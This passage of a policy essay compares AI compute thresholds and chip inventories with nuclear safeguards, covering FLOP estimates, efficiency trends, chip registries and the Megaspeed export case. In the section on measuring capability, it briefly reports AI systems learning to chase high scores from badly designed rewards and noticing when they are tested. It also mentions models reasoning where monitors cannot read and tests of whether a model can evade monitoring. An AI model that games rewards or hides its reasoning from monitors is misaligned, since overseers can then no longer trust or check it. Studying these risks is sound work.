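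The nearest AI equivalent is an amount of computation. Several laws use 10^26 FLOP, and a short calculation gives the number of chips behind that total. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. In a large training run the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so assume that they achieve 40 percent of the peak, or 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. One chip therefore contributes about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP, and

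10^26 ÷ (3.1 × 10^21) ≈ 32,000 chips.

That is a large installation, drawing tens of megawatts. The number of chips needed depends on how long the developer is willing to wait, since 10,000 chips would finish the same run in about 290 days. It also depends on what counts as an operation, an ambiguity that doesn't arise when fissile material is measured in kilograms. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with the 16-bit numbers assumed here, so a developer who can train in 8 bits needs only about 16,000 chips for the same nominal number of operations. For Nvidia's newer Rubin chips the ratio is 4.4, according to Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, in a reply to backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

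Accounts differ on how 10^26 FLOP compares with the largest training runs of 2026. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, associates the leading models with roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). A run of that size would need 320,000 H100s for 90 days. But on December 4, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some much less. The Chinese outlet IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), reports that these include models that advanced the frontier.

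Both can be right, because developers differ in efficiency and "most" allows exceptions. Nesov, an outsider, guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that a larger model whose training Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10^27. McCandlish's figure comes from the company itself, and it means a rule set at 10^26 FLOP would already miss some very capable models.

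### How fast the number shrinks

Better network designs, training procedures and data keep reducing the computation needed to get the same result. If they make training three times as efficient each year, a model that took 32,000 H100s for 90 days would need about 11,000 for the same 90 days after one year, and 3,600 after two. If the rule's threshold stayed at 10^26 FLOP, a developer could by then use a ninth of that computation to build a model that policymakers considered dangerous when they set the threshold.

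It is reasonable to assume that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance falls by a factor of three each year. In a 2024 study for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that it had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Eight months corresponds to a factor of 2.8 a year, and the range to factors between 1.8 and 5.3.

A more recent experiment measured the gains from data and training recipes separately. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six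 years, or 1.9-fold a year. This is probably an underestimate for leading companies, which keep their best methods private. The largest models in the experiment also used only 10^19 FLOP, one ten-millionth of the reference run, and some methods may help more at a larger scale.

| Efficiency gain per year | H100s needed now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | 32,000 | 17,000 | 8,900 | 2,500 |
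| 3 times | 32,000 | 11,000 | 3,600 | 400 |
| 5.3 times | 32,000 | 6,100 | 1,100 | 40 |

All rows assume a 90-day run at 40 percent utilization. Newer chips don't change these figures, which use the H100 as a fixed unit, but they further reduce the number of physical chips needed.

Data from 2026 suggest that even three may be too low. In November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the text-prediction stage of training, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

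How this affects a fixed threshold depends on where the improvement came from. Researchers define effective compute as the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Over a short range, each doubling of effective compute lowers the loss by a similar amount, so a sevenfold faster fall implies roughly seven times as many doublings a year. Chips alone could hardly account for the whole change, and a threshold in FLOP would count only the doublings that came from using more chips for longer, not those that came from better methods and data.

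The pseudonymous commenter gw offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. It solved the problem in early 2026, then applied two years of accumulated research at once, using spare computing capacity. If so, the line is steep because OpenAI was catching up, and it should flatten. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) recounts another suggestion, from the philosopher Toby Ord, that the curve's shape could be a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits to having used only a small amount of test text.

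Anthropic's figures fit the catch-up story fairly well. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's disclosures, its loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.02 a year. By November it was 0.237 for the best released model and 0.225 for the best internal one. The pace since April is about double the earlier one if the internal model is counted, but has hardly changed if only released models are. Anthropic measured its loss on different text, so the levels are not comparable with OpenAI's, but an industry-wide sevenfold acceleration would probably be easier to see.

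A fixed threshold would not work under either explanation. If OpenAI was catching up, two years of drift happened in a few months, and a rule that assumed steady progress would have been too strict in 2025 and too lax by the summer of 2026. The best central estimate is still about threefold a year, but there is a real chance that the current rate is higher.

### Reinforcement learning and long answers

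Total training compute was a better guide to capability when pretraining made up nearly all of it. Developers now put much more work into reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives them capability scores of 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

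A rule can count this computation too, and California's does. The forum comment *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimates that by the time of Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, reinforcement learning used almost as much computation as pretraining. A developer who uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP for each exceeds a 10^26 FLOP threshold only if the rule counts both. But most of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into generating the model's attempts at tasks, which on the chips looks much like serving customers. A developer can also start from someone else's open-weight model and do only the additional training. That run looks small unless the rule adds the original developer's computation to the total.

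A count of training computation leaves out inference, the computation a model uses to produce answers. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, do better on hard problems when they write more. An answer a hundred times as long takes about a hundred times the computation, but the training total stays the same. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, progress on three of four capability measures sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. Epoch cannot separate the effects of heavier reinforcement learning and longer inference, because both came within the same few months. The fourth measure, a coding test that allows only five submissions and no outside tools, did not show a speedup, which is consistent with the idea that much of the gain depends on letting the model work for longer.

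None of this explains away Anthropic's disclosure. According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified that the totals below 10^26 FLOP already include reinforcement learning.

### Measuring capability instead

If computation is a poor proxy, a rule could be based on measurements of the model itself. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to use perplexity, which is another way of expressing pretraining loss. A model that always gives the correct next fragment of text a one-in-two chance has a perplexity of 2, and a model that predicts better has a lower perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of what AI systems can do comes from training a good predictor of text, so developers should compare how well their models predict it. Pachocki also proposes that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements,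 and pass each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

Perplexity has advantages over a FLOP count. It reflects improvements in algorithms and data, which a compute threshold misses. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and it keeps falling after models reach full marks on ordinary benchmarks.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, one of which is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. In the figures that 机器之心 reproduces from the post, GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but a much lower capability score (137 against 149). A limit between the two losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable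 o3.

Kaplan also thinks loss is too easy to manipulate. A developer can change how training winds down, or add a second training objective, and worsen the loss without making the finished product worse. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this costs the developer almost nothing. Understating a benchmark score is harder, because the developer must either sell a worse product or lie about the score. Plutonium doesn't have this problem, because a plant operator can't make 8 kilograms weigh less.

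The remaining drawback is that capping pretraining would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning on smaller models. Kaplan suspects this is more dangerous because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase high scores. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, the misbehavior score fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. This evidence is thin, and the largest model was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. Kaplan also acknowledges that strong pretrained models may do more of their reasoning where monitors cannot read it.

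An inspectorate would also have to compare models that split text into fragments in different ways, which changes their scores. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* proposes a correction that makes the scores comparable. If one model splits a passage into 1,250 fragments with a perplexity of 4 and another splits it into 1,000, the first model's perplexity, recalculated for 1,000 fragments, is about 5.7 (4 raised to the power 1.25). Choosing the test text is harder, because it has to stay out of every developer's training data. OpenAI used its own code, which foreign inspectors and rival companies are unlikely to see.

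Even the relation between loss and capability is unsettled. In 2026, the loss of OpenAI's models broke its trend, while general capability indices did not. METR's researchers suggest that differences in how well models use longer outputs explain the gap, but Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note.

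Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators inside the companies would check unreleased models. Together these measures describe danger better than any single number, but they require access to the model, and an inspector needs a reason to ask for it. Compute thresholds can still provide that reason, because an inspector can estimate what a building full of chips could train before anyone has trained it.

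### Thresholds in laws and treaty proposals

Existing and proposed thresholds differ by a factor of ten thousand. The last column converts each total into the number of H100s needed to reach it in 90 days at 40 percent utilization.

| Rule or proposal | Threshold | Effect | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023, revoked in 2025 | 10^26 FLOP | Developer reports the run | 32,000 |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Safety duties for frontier developers | 32,000 |
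| European Union's AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk | 3,200 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, 2025 | 10^24 FLOP | Ban | 320 |
| The same draft | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring | 3 |

Some rules also count chips. The American executive order required reports on any cluster able to perform 10^20 operations a second, equal to about 100,000 H100e. The reference run's 32,000 chips would have fallen far below that threshold, even though the model they produced would have been reportable. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, covers much smaller clusters, starting at anything above 16 H100e. At 40 percent utilization, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where the draft's ban begins. The chip limit therefore leaves a wide margin for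 algorithms that need less computation.

Since June 2026 Anthropic has advocated a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, according to IT之家, and McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. In a post that 24/7 Wall St. reproduced in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks objects that a bill Anthropic wrote with that threshold would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley. His prediction is fair, because if efficiency triples every year, lowering the threshold tenfold makes up for only about two years of progress, after which Congress would have to lower it again.

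Sacks wants the law to cover only companies at the frontier, so his threshold should rise as the largest training runs grow. Safeguards are meant to keep a particular dangerous capability under inspection, so their threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient. If it started at 10^26 FLOP in 2027 and fell by a factor of three each year, it would be 1.1 × 10^25 in 2029 and 1.4 × 10^23 in 2033, when 44 H100s could complete a run of that size in 90 days.

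SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, and the European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold without new legislation. A treaty would need a stronger mechanism, because members who disagree tend to leave the text as it is, and a fixed threshold becomes weaker every month. The drafters could write the annual reduction into the treaty and let a technical committee slow it or speed it up based on evidence, so that the threshold would keep falling even if members deadlocked. A fixed threshold is certain to become wrong, though the schedule would sometimes be wrong too, as the uneven progress of 2024 to 2026 suggests.

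No schedule for lowering the threshold can continue indefinitely, because the threshold would eventually cover the hardware of ordinary businesses and universities. This worries backslashN, who points to Plan A, a proposal under which developers would publish their algorithmic advances and inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. If small clusters are enough, the plan provides less time than its designers expected. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. Nesov guesses that recent methods cut the compute needed for a model like Fable 5.0 from 3 × 10^26 to 10^26 FLOP, which would still require a great many chips.

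Kaplan's post gives a better reason to keep monitoring hardware. Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, but still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. A company with 100,000 chips could keep every run below that threshold and still lead the world. An agreement could therefore base its main threshold on the number of chips held, regardless of how they are used, and treat the size of individual runs only as a supplement. That would be closer to the practice of the IAEA, which counts stored plutonium even if no one is building a bomb.

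## Keeping an inventory of chips

A limit on how many chips a company or country may hold works only if someone can count them. Nuclear inspectors have done a harder version of this job for half a century, because much of the material they track is powder or liquid.

### How nuclear accounts balance

Under the IAEA's 1972 template, each state divides its nuclear sites into material balance areas. A material balance area is a plant, or part of one, where the operator can measure everything that enters and leaves and can take stock of what is inside. The operator records each movement, and the state reports the changes to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month. About once a year the operator measures the whole stock, and IAEA inspectors repeat some of the measurements. The accounts then come down to one sum:

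material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

A store that begins the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 120 and ships 90 should end with 530. If the operator finds 527, then 3 kilograms are unaccounted for. Such a difference can arise without theft, because scales and laboratory analyses are never exact and some material sticks to pipes and filters. The difference is rarely zero and can even be negative, so inspectors have to judge whether it is larger than measurement error can explain.

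In a large plant, the measurement error alone can equal several bombs' worth of plutonium. The Rokkasho reprocessing plant in northern Japan is designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, which would yield about 8 tonnes of plutonium. The usual international benchmark for such a plant is a material balance with a standard deviation of 1 percent of throughput, which at Rokkasho would be 80 kilograms of plutonium, or ten significant quantities. For the IAEA to have a 95 percent chance of noticing a loss, with no more than a 5 percent chance of accusing an honest operator, the loss would have to reach about 3.3 standard deviations, or 264 kilograms. That is 33 significant quantities.

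Closing the balance every month, when a twelfth of the throughput is about 670 kilograms, reduces the standard deviation to 6.7 kilograms and the detectable loss to about 22. But a miscalibrated instrument makes the same error every month, and a patient thief can take a few kilograms at a time. Errors accumulated at Japan's older reprocessing plant in Tokai. In 2003 the Japanese government disclosed that the plant had recovered 206 kilograms less plutonium than it should have over about 25 years, a gap of about 3 percent. The government attributed most of the gap to plutonium left in waste and overestimates of what the fuel had contained. Nobody found evidence of theft, but the accounts alone could not have ruled it out.

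### Seals and cameras

The IAEA therefore avoids measuring the same material twice where it can. Once inspectors have measured a container, they close it with a seal, and on the next visit they only have to check the seal. The traditional kind is a metal cap, about the size of a coin, that locks over the ends of a wire. Technicians record the scratches on its inner surface beforehand and compare them afterwards, so a forger would have to reproduce them. Newer seals run a loop of optical fiber through the latch and log the time of any opening. A seal makes it very hard to open the container without leaving evidence, although it doesn't stop anyone from opening it.

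Cameras cover places that inspectors cannot seal, such as the pond where a reactor's cranes move spent fuel. They sit in tamper-evident housings, take pictures at set intervals and digitally sign each image so that nobody can substitute another. Inspectors review the pictures for events the operator did not declare, such as the arrival of a shipping cask.

If this record has a gap, the IAEA may be unable to fill it. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras, including some at workshops that made centrifuge parts. The agency later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about how many centrifuges Iran had produced and held, and could not restore it. Its inspectors were still visiting the enrichment plants at the time. This is a discouraging precedent for tracking chips, which resemble centrifuges more than uranium.

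### Counting chips

Some nuclear material comes in pieces that inspectors can count. A power reactor runs on a few hundred fuel assemblies, bundles of metal tubes about four meters long, and each assembly has its own number. A count has no measurement error, so it should match the records exactly, and even one missing assembly needs an explanation.

Chips can be counted individually, as nuclear fuel assemblies are. Manufacturers give each chip a serial number, and Nvidia's H100 and its successors also contain a secret cryptographic key. An inspector can send such a chip a random number and get back a signature that no other chip could produce. With a complete list of chips and access to every machine, an inspectorate could in principle account for every chip.

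Fuel assemblies are much easier to track than AI chips. They weigh hundreds of kilograms, they are lethally radioactive after use, and hardly anyone except a reactor operator wants one. An AI chip fits in a suitcase, costs tens of thousands of dollars and has many buyers. Owners also resell chips, send them for repair, strip them for parts and scrap them.

An inventory would also have to cover a great many chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China by the end of 2025, or roughly 3 percent of the world stock. That implies that manufacturers sold a little over 20 million H100e from 2022 through 2025. According to Epoch AI's running statistics page, *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If that pace holds, the stock will reach about 50 million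 H100e by the end of 2026.

Nobody keeps a worldwide record of chips, so Epoch has to estimate these totals from financial reports, company disclosures and customs records. The IAEA, by contrast, holds copies of the accounts for all the material it safeguards.

Such a ledger would have to be very complete. The 32,000 H100s of the reference training run are only 0.16 percent of a stock of 20 million, so a ledger could be 99.8 percent complete and still leave out enough chips for the run. The tolerable error also shrinks each year, by a factor of 7.5 if the stock grows 2.5-fold and better methods cut the chips needed for a given capability to a third.

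Dividing the world into balance areas, with a separate account for each data center, greatly reduces this problem. A site with 100,000 chips could not lose 32,000 of them unnoticed. To divert that many, a cheat would have to take 32 chips from each of 1,000 sites, falsify 1,000 sets of records, and then gather the chips or link them over a network.

### What a chip registry would record

Sastry and colleagues, among others, have proposed an international registry of AI chips. The manufacturer would open an entry for each chip when it left the factory, and the entry would stay open until someone proved that the chip no longer existed.

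| What an entry would record | Purpose | Nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number and cryptographic identity | Tells one chip from another | Number on a fuel assembly |
| Model, performance in H100e, factory and date | Lets the registry add up capacity and check it against factory output | Weight and enrichment |
| Owner and ultimate parent company | Exposes shell companies | Operator of the plant |
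| Site, rack and server | Tells inspectors where to look | Material balance area |
| Each transfer, confirmed by seller and buyer | Reveals an omission by either one | Matching reports from shipper and receiver |
| Large rentals | Identifies the user when it is not the owner | None |
| Condition: working, in repair, lost or destroyed | Allows the entry to close | Measured waste |
| Last inspection and seal number | Preserves continuity of knowledge | The same |

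It is most important that both the buyer and the seller confirm each transfer. If only the seller reports it, the seller can name a buyer who never received anything. Resellers make confirmation harder, because a dealer with crates of chips will not want to unpack and power up every one to get its signature. A registry would probably have to accept the serial number on the box until the chip reached a data center, so the chip itself would go unchecked while resellers held it.

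If the registry accepted a form as proof that a chip had failed, an owner could also report working chips as broken and sell them. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips and faulty chip memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. That is equivalent to about 9 percent of the chips a year, although a restart or a repair can fix many such faults. If only one fault in ten ended with a scrapped chip, a stock of 20 million would still lose about 180,000 a year, enough for five or six reference runs. The registry would have to inspect each dead chip, or at least collect one old chip for every replacement.

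A chip registry could exempt laboratories with only a handful of chips, much as the IAEA's template lets a state exempt up to a kilogram of plutonium in total. But if every buyer of 16 chips or fewer were exempt, 2,000 front companies could buy enough between them for a reference run. The nuclear exemption avoids this problem because its limit applies to the whole country. A registry could also set a national limit, or it could register small owners' chips without inspecting them.

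A refundable deposit might give owners a reason to keep their entries current. The manufacturer would pay, say, 5 percent of the chip's price into a fund, and whoever held the chip would get the money back in yearly installments as long as the record was accurate. This could work on careless owners, but it would hardly deter smugglers, because restricted chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI.

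Chips that have already been sold are the hardest to inventory. When a state first accepts safeguards, it has to declare all its nuclear material, and the IAEA has to work out whether the declaration is complete. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The agency's samples indicated several operations, which suggested that there was more plutonium. Chips carry no comparable chemical record. Inspectors could still compare a country's declaration with the sales records of the few companies that design and make advanced chips, but this would not help with chips that China makes for itself unless China shared its factories' records.

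Rapid growth makes the old stock matter less over time. If a registry started at the end of 2026 and covered only new chips, and total capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, then after one year the registry would cover 60 percent of all the capacity ever sold, after two years 84 percent, and after three years 94 percent. The 50 million H100e it missed would still be enough for about 1,500 reference runs at once, so the registry would need to include the larger old clusters too.

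### The Megaspeed audit

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, has been something like a public test of chip accounting. Megaspeed buys Nvidia servers, installs them in Southeast Asian data centers and rents them out to customers including Alibaba. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) collects figures reported by Bloomberg and others. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion. In late 2025, Nvidia checked the stock at the US government's request and found about 86,000.

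The balance is simple. Megaspeed started with nothing, so with no recorded shipments out, the chips unaccounted for are

0 + 136,000 − 0 − 86,000 = 50,000.

Epoch AI believes most of these chips were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation and estimates their total computing power at about 111,000 H100e, which would be enough for three reference runs at once. Megaspeed has denied smuggling any chips. Nvidia later said that it had visited more Megaspeed warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that Nvidia "counted every one." Grunewald suspects that smugglers supply a good part of China's computing power, but says the evidence that Megaspeed smuggled chips is weaker than the evidence that it rented chips to Chinese firms.

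An IAEA inspector would have started with the receipts and asked each supplier for a list to compare with Megaspeed's own. The figure of 136,000 imported chips comes from the press, and it is unclear what the gap means. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, describes it as an error in the sales records, in which Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed that was 50,000 too low. This could explain why Nvidia told Bloomberg in mid-November 2025 that its checks had found no chips missing, since a check against that count would not have looked for the other 50,000. That is only a guess, but comparing the sellers' lists with the buyer's would have settled it.

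The units were also unclear. Nvidia catalogued servers and racks "equivalent to" 86,000 chips, so the total involved a conversion. InternetUA's *Чипи Nvidia на $13,3 млрд для клієнтів із Китаю* (2026) summarizes internal Megaspeed records, obtained by Reuters, that list orders by the system. One order covers 440 Blackwell systems for $1.52 billion. At about $3.5 million each, these are probably full racks, which normally hold 72 chips, so the order would come to nearly 32,000 chips. Anyone who took a "system" to mean an eight-chip server would undercount the chips by a factor of nine.

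A nuclear balance also has a fixed closing date, and inspectors account separately for anything in transit. Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, and the government has since allowed it to send parts and replacements. Yet according to Stanciuc, Malaysian trade records show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips that November, five months into the ban. If the 136,000 includes them, chips still in their crates could be an innocent explanation for a third of the gap, though the imports themselves would remain unexplained.

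The next step is a physical check. Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data center operators, two of which said they had no Megaspeed hardware. IAEA inspectors would have gone to the sites themselves and asked to see particular chips. The government would have learned more from a check of ten chips than from a tour of the racks. If 50,000 of 136,000 chips were absent and the inspectors picked ten serial numbers at random from a complete list, the chance that all ten would be present is 0.63 to the power of 10, or about 1 percent.

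Nvidia said in December 2025 that the additional warehouses held the missing hardware, but did not say how many chips it found there. The inspectors would have treated the shortfall as unresolved until they had a count for each warehouse. They would also have sealed the halls they had already counted, so that an operator could not move the same servers to the next site and have them counted again. Reading every serial number would also reveal double counting, but it would not detect chips being removed a week later.

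The IAEA also would not have let the supplier count the chips. Nvidia had sold them, and a large shortfall would have embarrassed it. The latest audit has a similar weakness, because Megaspeed hired the firm that will do the counting. *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance* (Cheong, 2026) reports a company statement of November 12 that the firm will conduct a comprehensive inventory of Megaspeed's chips. Megaspeed also says that it has cooperated with US inspections. The IAEA would treat such an inventory as the operator's own count and begin its checks from there.

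### The case in December 2026

The US government began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, long before the audit. In May 2025, Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its record of sales to the company, Gioino reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026). They had to ask because no registry held the information. In June, American officials carried out an in-person check in Singapore with local police, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

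In late November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which in practice cuts the company off from American technology. The rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not state that a diversion occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. The Reuters documents record $13.3 billion in contracts but do not prove that any hardware reached China.

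Huang has partly changed his position. Lawmakers from the House of Representatives questioned him for 11 hours on December 1, and according to the committee's summary he could not say how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed. The senior Democrat present said that Huang now accepted that some Nvidia chips had gone to China. Two days later he told a Senate committee that he believed smuggling was happening (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*), but he did not say that Megaspeed was responsible. His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), says that he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia is still investigating; the count is still unresolved a full year after the audit.

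It may also be getting harder to finish. Megaspeed's landlord at one Malaysian site has ended its contract and given the 68.4 megawatts to another tenant, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, that could power about 35,000 to 45,000 chips. An inspector would want to seal any chips that left the building and track them to their next site.

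Nvidia has begun its own partial inventory. Since November 30, it has required cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in AI chips to run its Fleet Intelligence software, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The software reports on the chips in a server and estimates whether they are in an authorized place. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the software covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if each chip counts as 2.5 H100e, that is only about 1 percent of the world stock at the end of 2025. The software also works only while the server is running, so it cannot report on unplugged chips in a warehouse, where Nvidia says it found Megaspeed's missing hardware.

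## Stopping chips from being diverted across borders

Chips are easiest to lose track of while they are being shipped from the seller to the data center, because an unpowered chip cannot respond to a query. Uranium and plutonium give off radiation wherever they are, so border guards can try to detect it. How much this helps depends on the material, and it helps much less with highly enriched uranium than people often assume.

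### What border monitors can detect

Decaying uranium and plutonium atoms emit gamma rays, a very penetrating kind of light, and a small share of the atoms split spontaneously and release neutrons. Customs services look for both with portal monitors, tall pillars on either side of a road or railway. Plastic blocks inside the pillars flash when a gamma ray hits them, and gas-filled tubes register neutrons. An alarm sounds if the count rises well above the natural background as a truck drives through. Cat litter, ceramic tiles and recent hospital patients also set off alarms, so officers follow up with a handheld instrument that identifies the isotope.

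Plutonium is fairly easy to detect in cargo. A significant quantity of weapons-grade plutonium, 8 kilograms, emits nearly half a million neutrons a second, while ordinary cargo emits almost none. Neutrons pass through lead, so a smuggler would have to shield the plutonium with a thick layer of plastic, water or another hydrogen-rich material.

A significant quantity of highly enriched uranium emits only around a hundred neutrons a second, about as many as cosmic rays send through a square meter of ground. Its main gamma ray is also weak. Half a millimeter of lead stops about half of these rays, and a centimeter stops all but roughly one in a million. The uranium itself absorbs most of the gamma rays it emits, so only those from near the surface escape.

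In 2002 and 2003, ABC News tested whether American ports would detect smuggled uranium. It borrowed a 6.8-kilogram cylinder of depleted uranium from the Natural Resources Defense Council, packed it in a lead-lined pipe and shipped it to New York and later to Los Angeles. Depleted uranium is useless for a bomb, but behind shielding it is at least as easy to detect as highly enriched uranium. Inspectors screened both containers and let them through. Ports have many more portal monitors now, but a centimeter of lead still hides uranium from them. The lead shows up as a dense block on an X-ray, but customs services X-ray only a small share of containers.

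Much of what a weapons program needs gives off no radiation. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group therefore require export licenses for reactor parts, centrifuge parts, and dual-use goods. Since 2004, a United Nations Security Council resolution has also required every state to control such exports and police its borders. However, buyers can still lie on the forms that licensing officers use to judge an export.

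Intelligence has sometimes made up for this. In October 2003, American and British agencies learned that the freighter *BBC China* was carrying centrifuge parts from Khan's network to Libya. The owner diverted the ship to Italy, where officials removed five containers holding thousands of parts. A port's detectors could not have distinguished these parts from ordinary machined metal. Another container on the same ship escaped notice and reached Libya the following March.

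### The nuclear trafficking record

The IAEA's database of incidents, which governments report voluntarily, lists more than 4,000 since 1993. Most concern things like lost industrial sources and contaminated scrap, but about 350 involve trafficking or malicious use. Roughly a dozen of those involve highly enriched uranium and two involve plutonium, in amounts from a few grams to about 3 kilograms. Including the well-documented thefts that predate the database, the known total is probably below 20 kilograms, less than one significant quantity of uranium.

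Police caught most of these smugglers through tips, stings or luck. In Prague in 1994, an anonymous tip led police to 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in a parked car. In 1992, police found 1.5 kilograms that an engineer at a Russian plant in Podolsk had taken in portions small enough to pass as normal processing losses. They found it only because they arrested him together with acquaintances who had stolen batteries. In 2010, two Armenians took 18 grams into Georgia by train in a lead-lined cigarette packet. The border detectors missed it, but the buyer was an undercover officer.

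A database of known cases cannot rule out large unknown ones. At a fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, more than 100 kilograms of highly enriched uranium went missing in the 1960s. Some American officials suspected it had gone to Israel, but nobody has proved it.

### What customs officers see of a chip

Customs officers face the same problem with chips that they faced with the *BBC China*. An AI server looks like any other server on an X-ray image, and shipping it to Malaysia may be legal even if sending it on to China is not. Officers therefore depend on paperwork and tips.

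In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe how an auditor could pick chips at random and check that the quantities and parties match across each chip's export license, invoice, carrier tracking data and warehouse receipts. Nvidia sells through server makers and a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers, so tracing every chip is not feasible. Documents can also be forged. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as low and think it would work mainly against unsophisticated cheats.

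Export controls also become weaker as chips are resold. Nvidia and the server makers are liable for a reseller's actions only if they know it intends to divert the chips, although they may not deliberately avoid finding out. American law still applies to a foreign reseller, but investigators need the cooperation of the reseller's country to see its books. Epoch AI notes that selling the chips is legal once they are in China. Under nuclear safeguards, both the exporting and the importing country are expected to report a transfer, but with diverted chips the importing country wants the goods and has little reason to report them.

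Some buyers can obtain chips without smuggling them, by ordering through front companies. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites allegations that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC this way. A border check would not have caught this, because the orders hid who the real customer was.

### How many chips reached China

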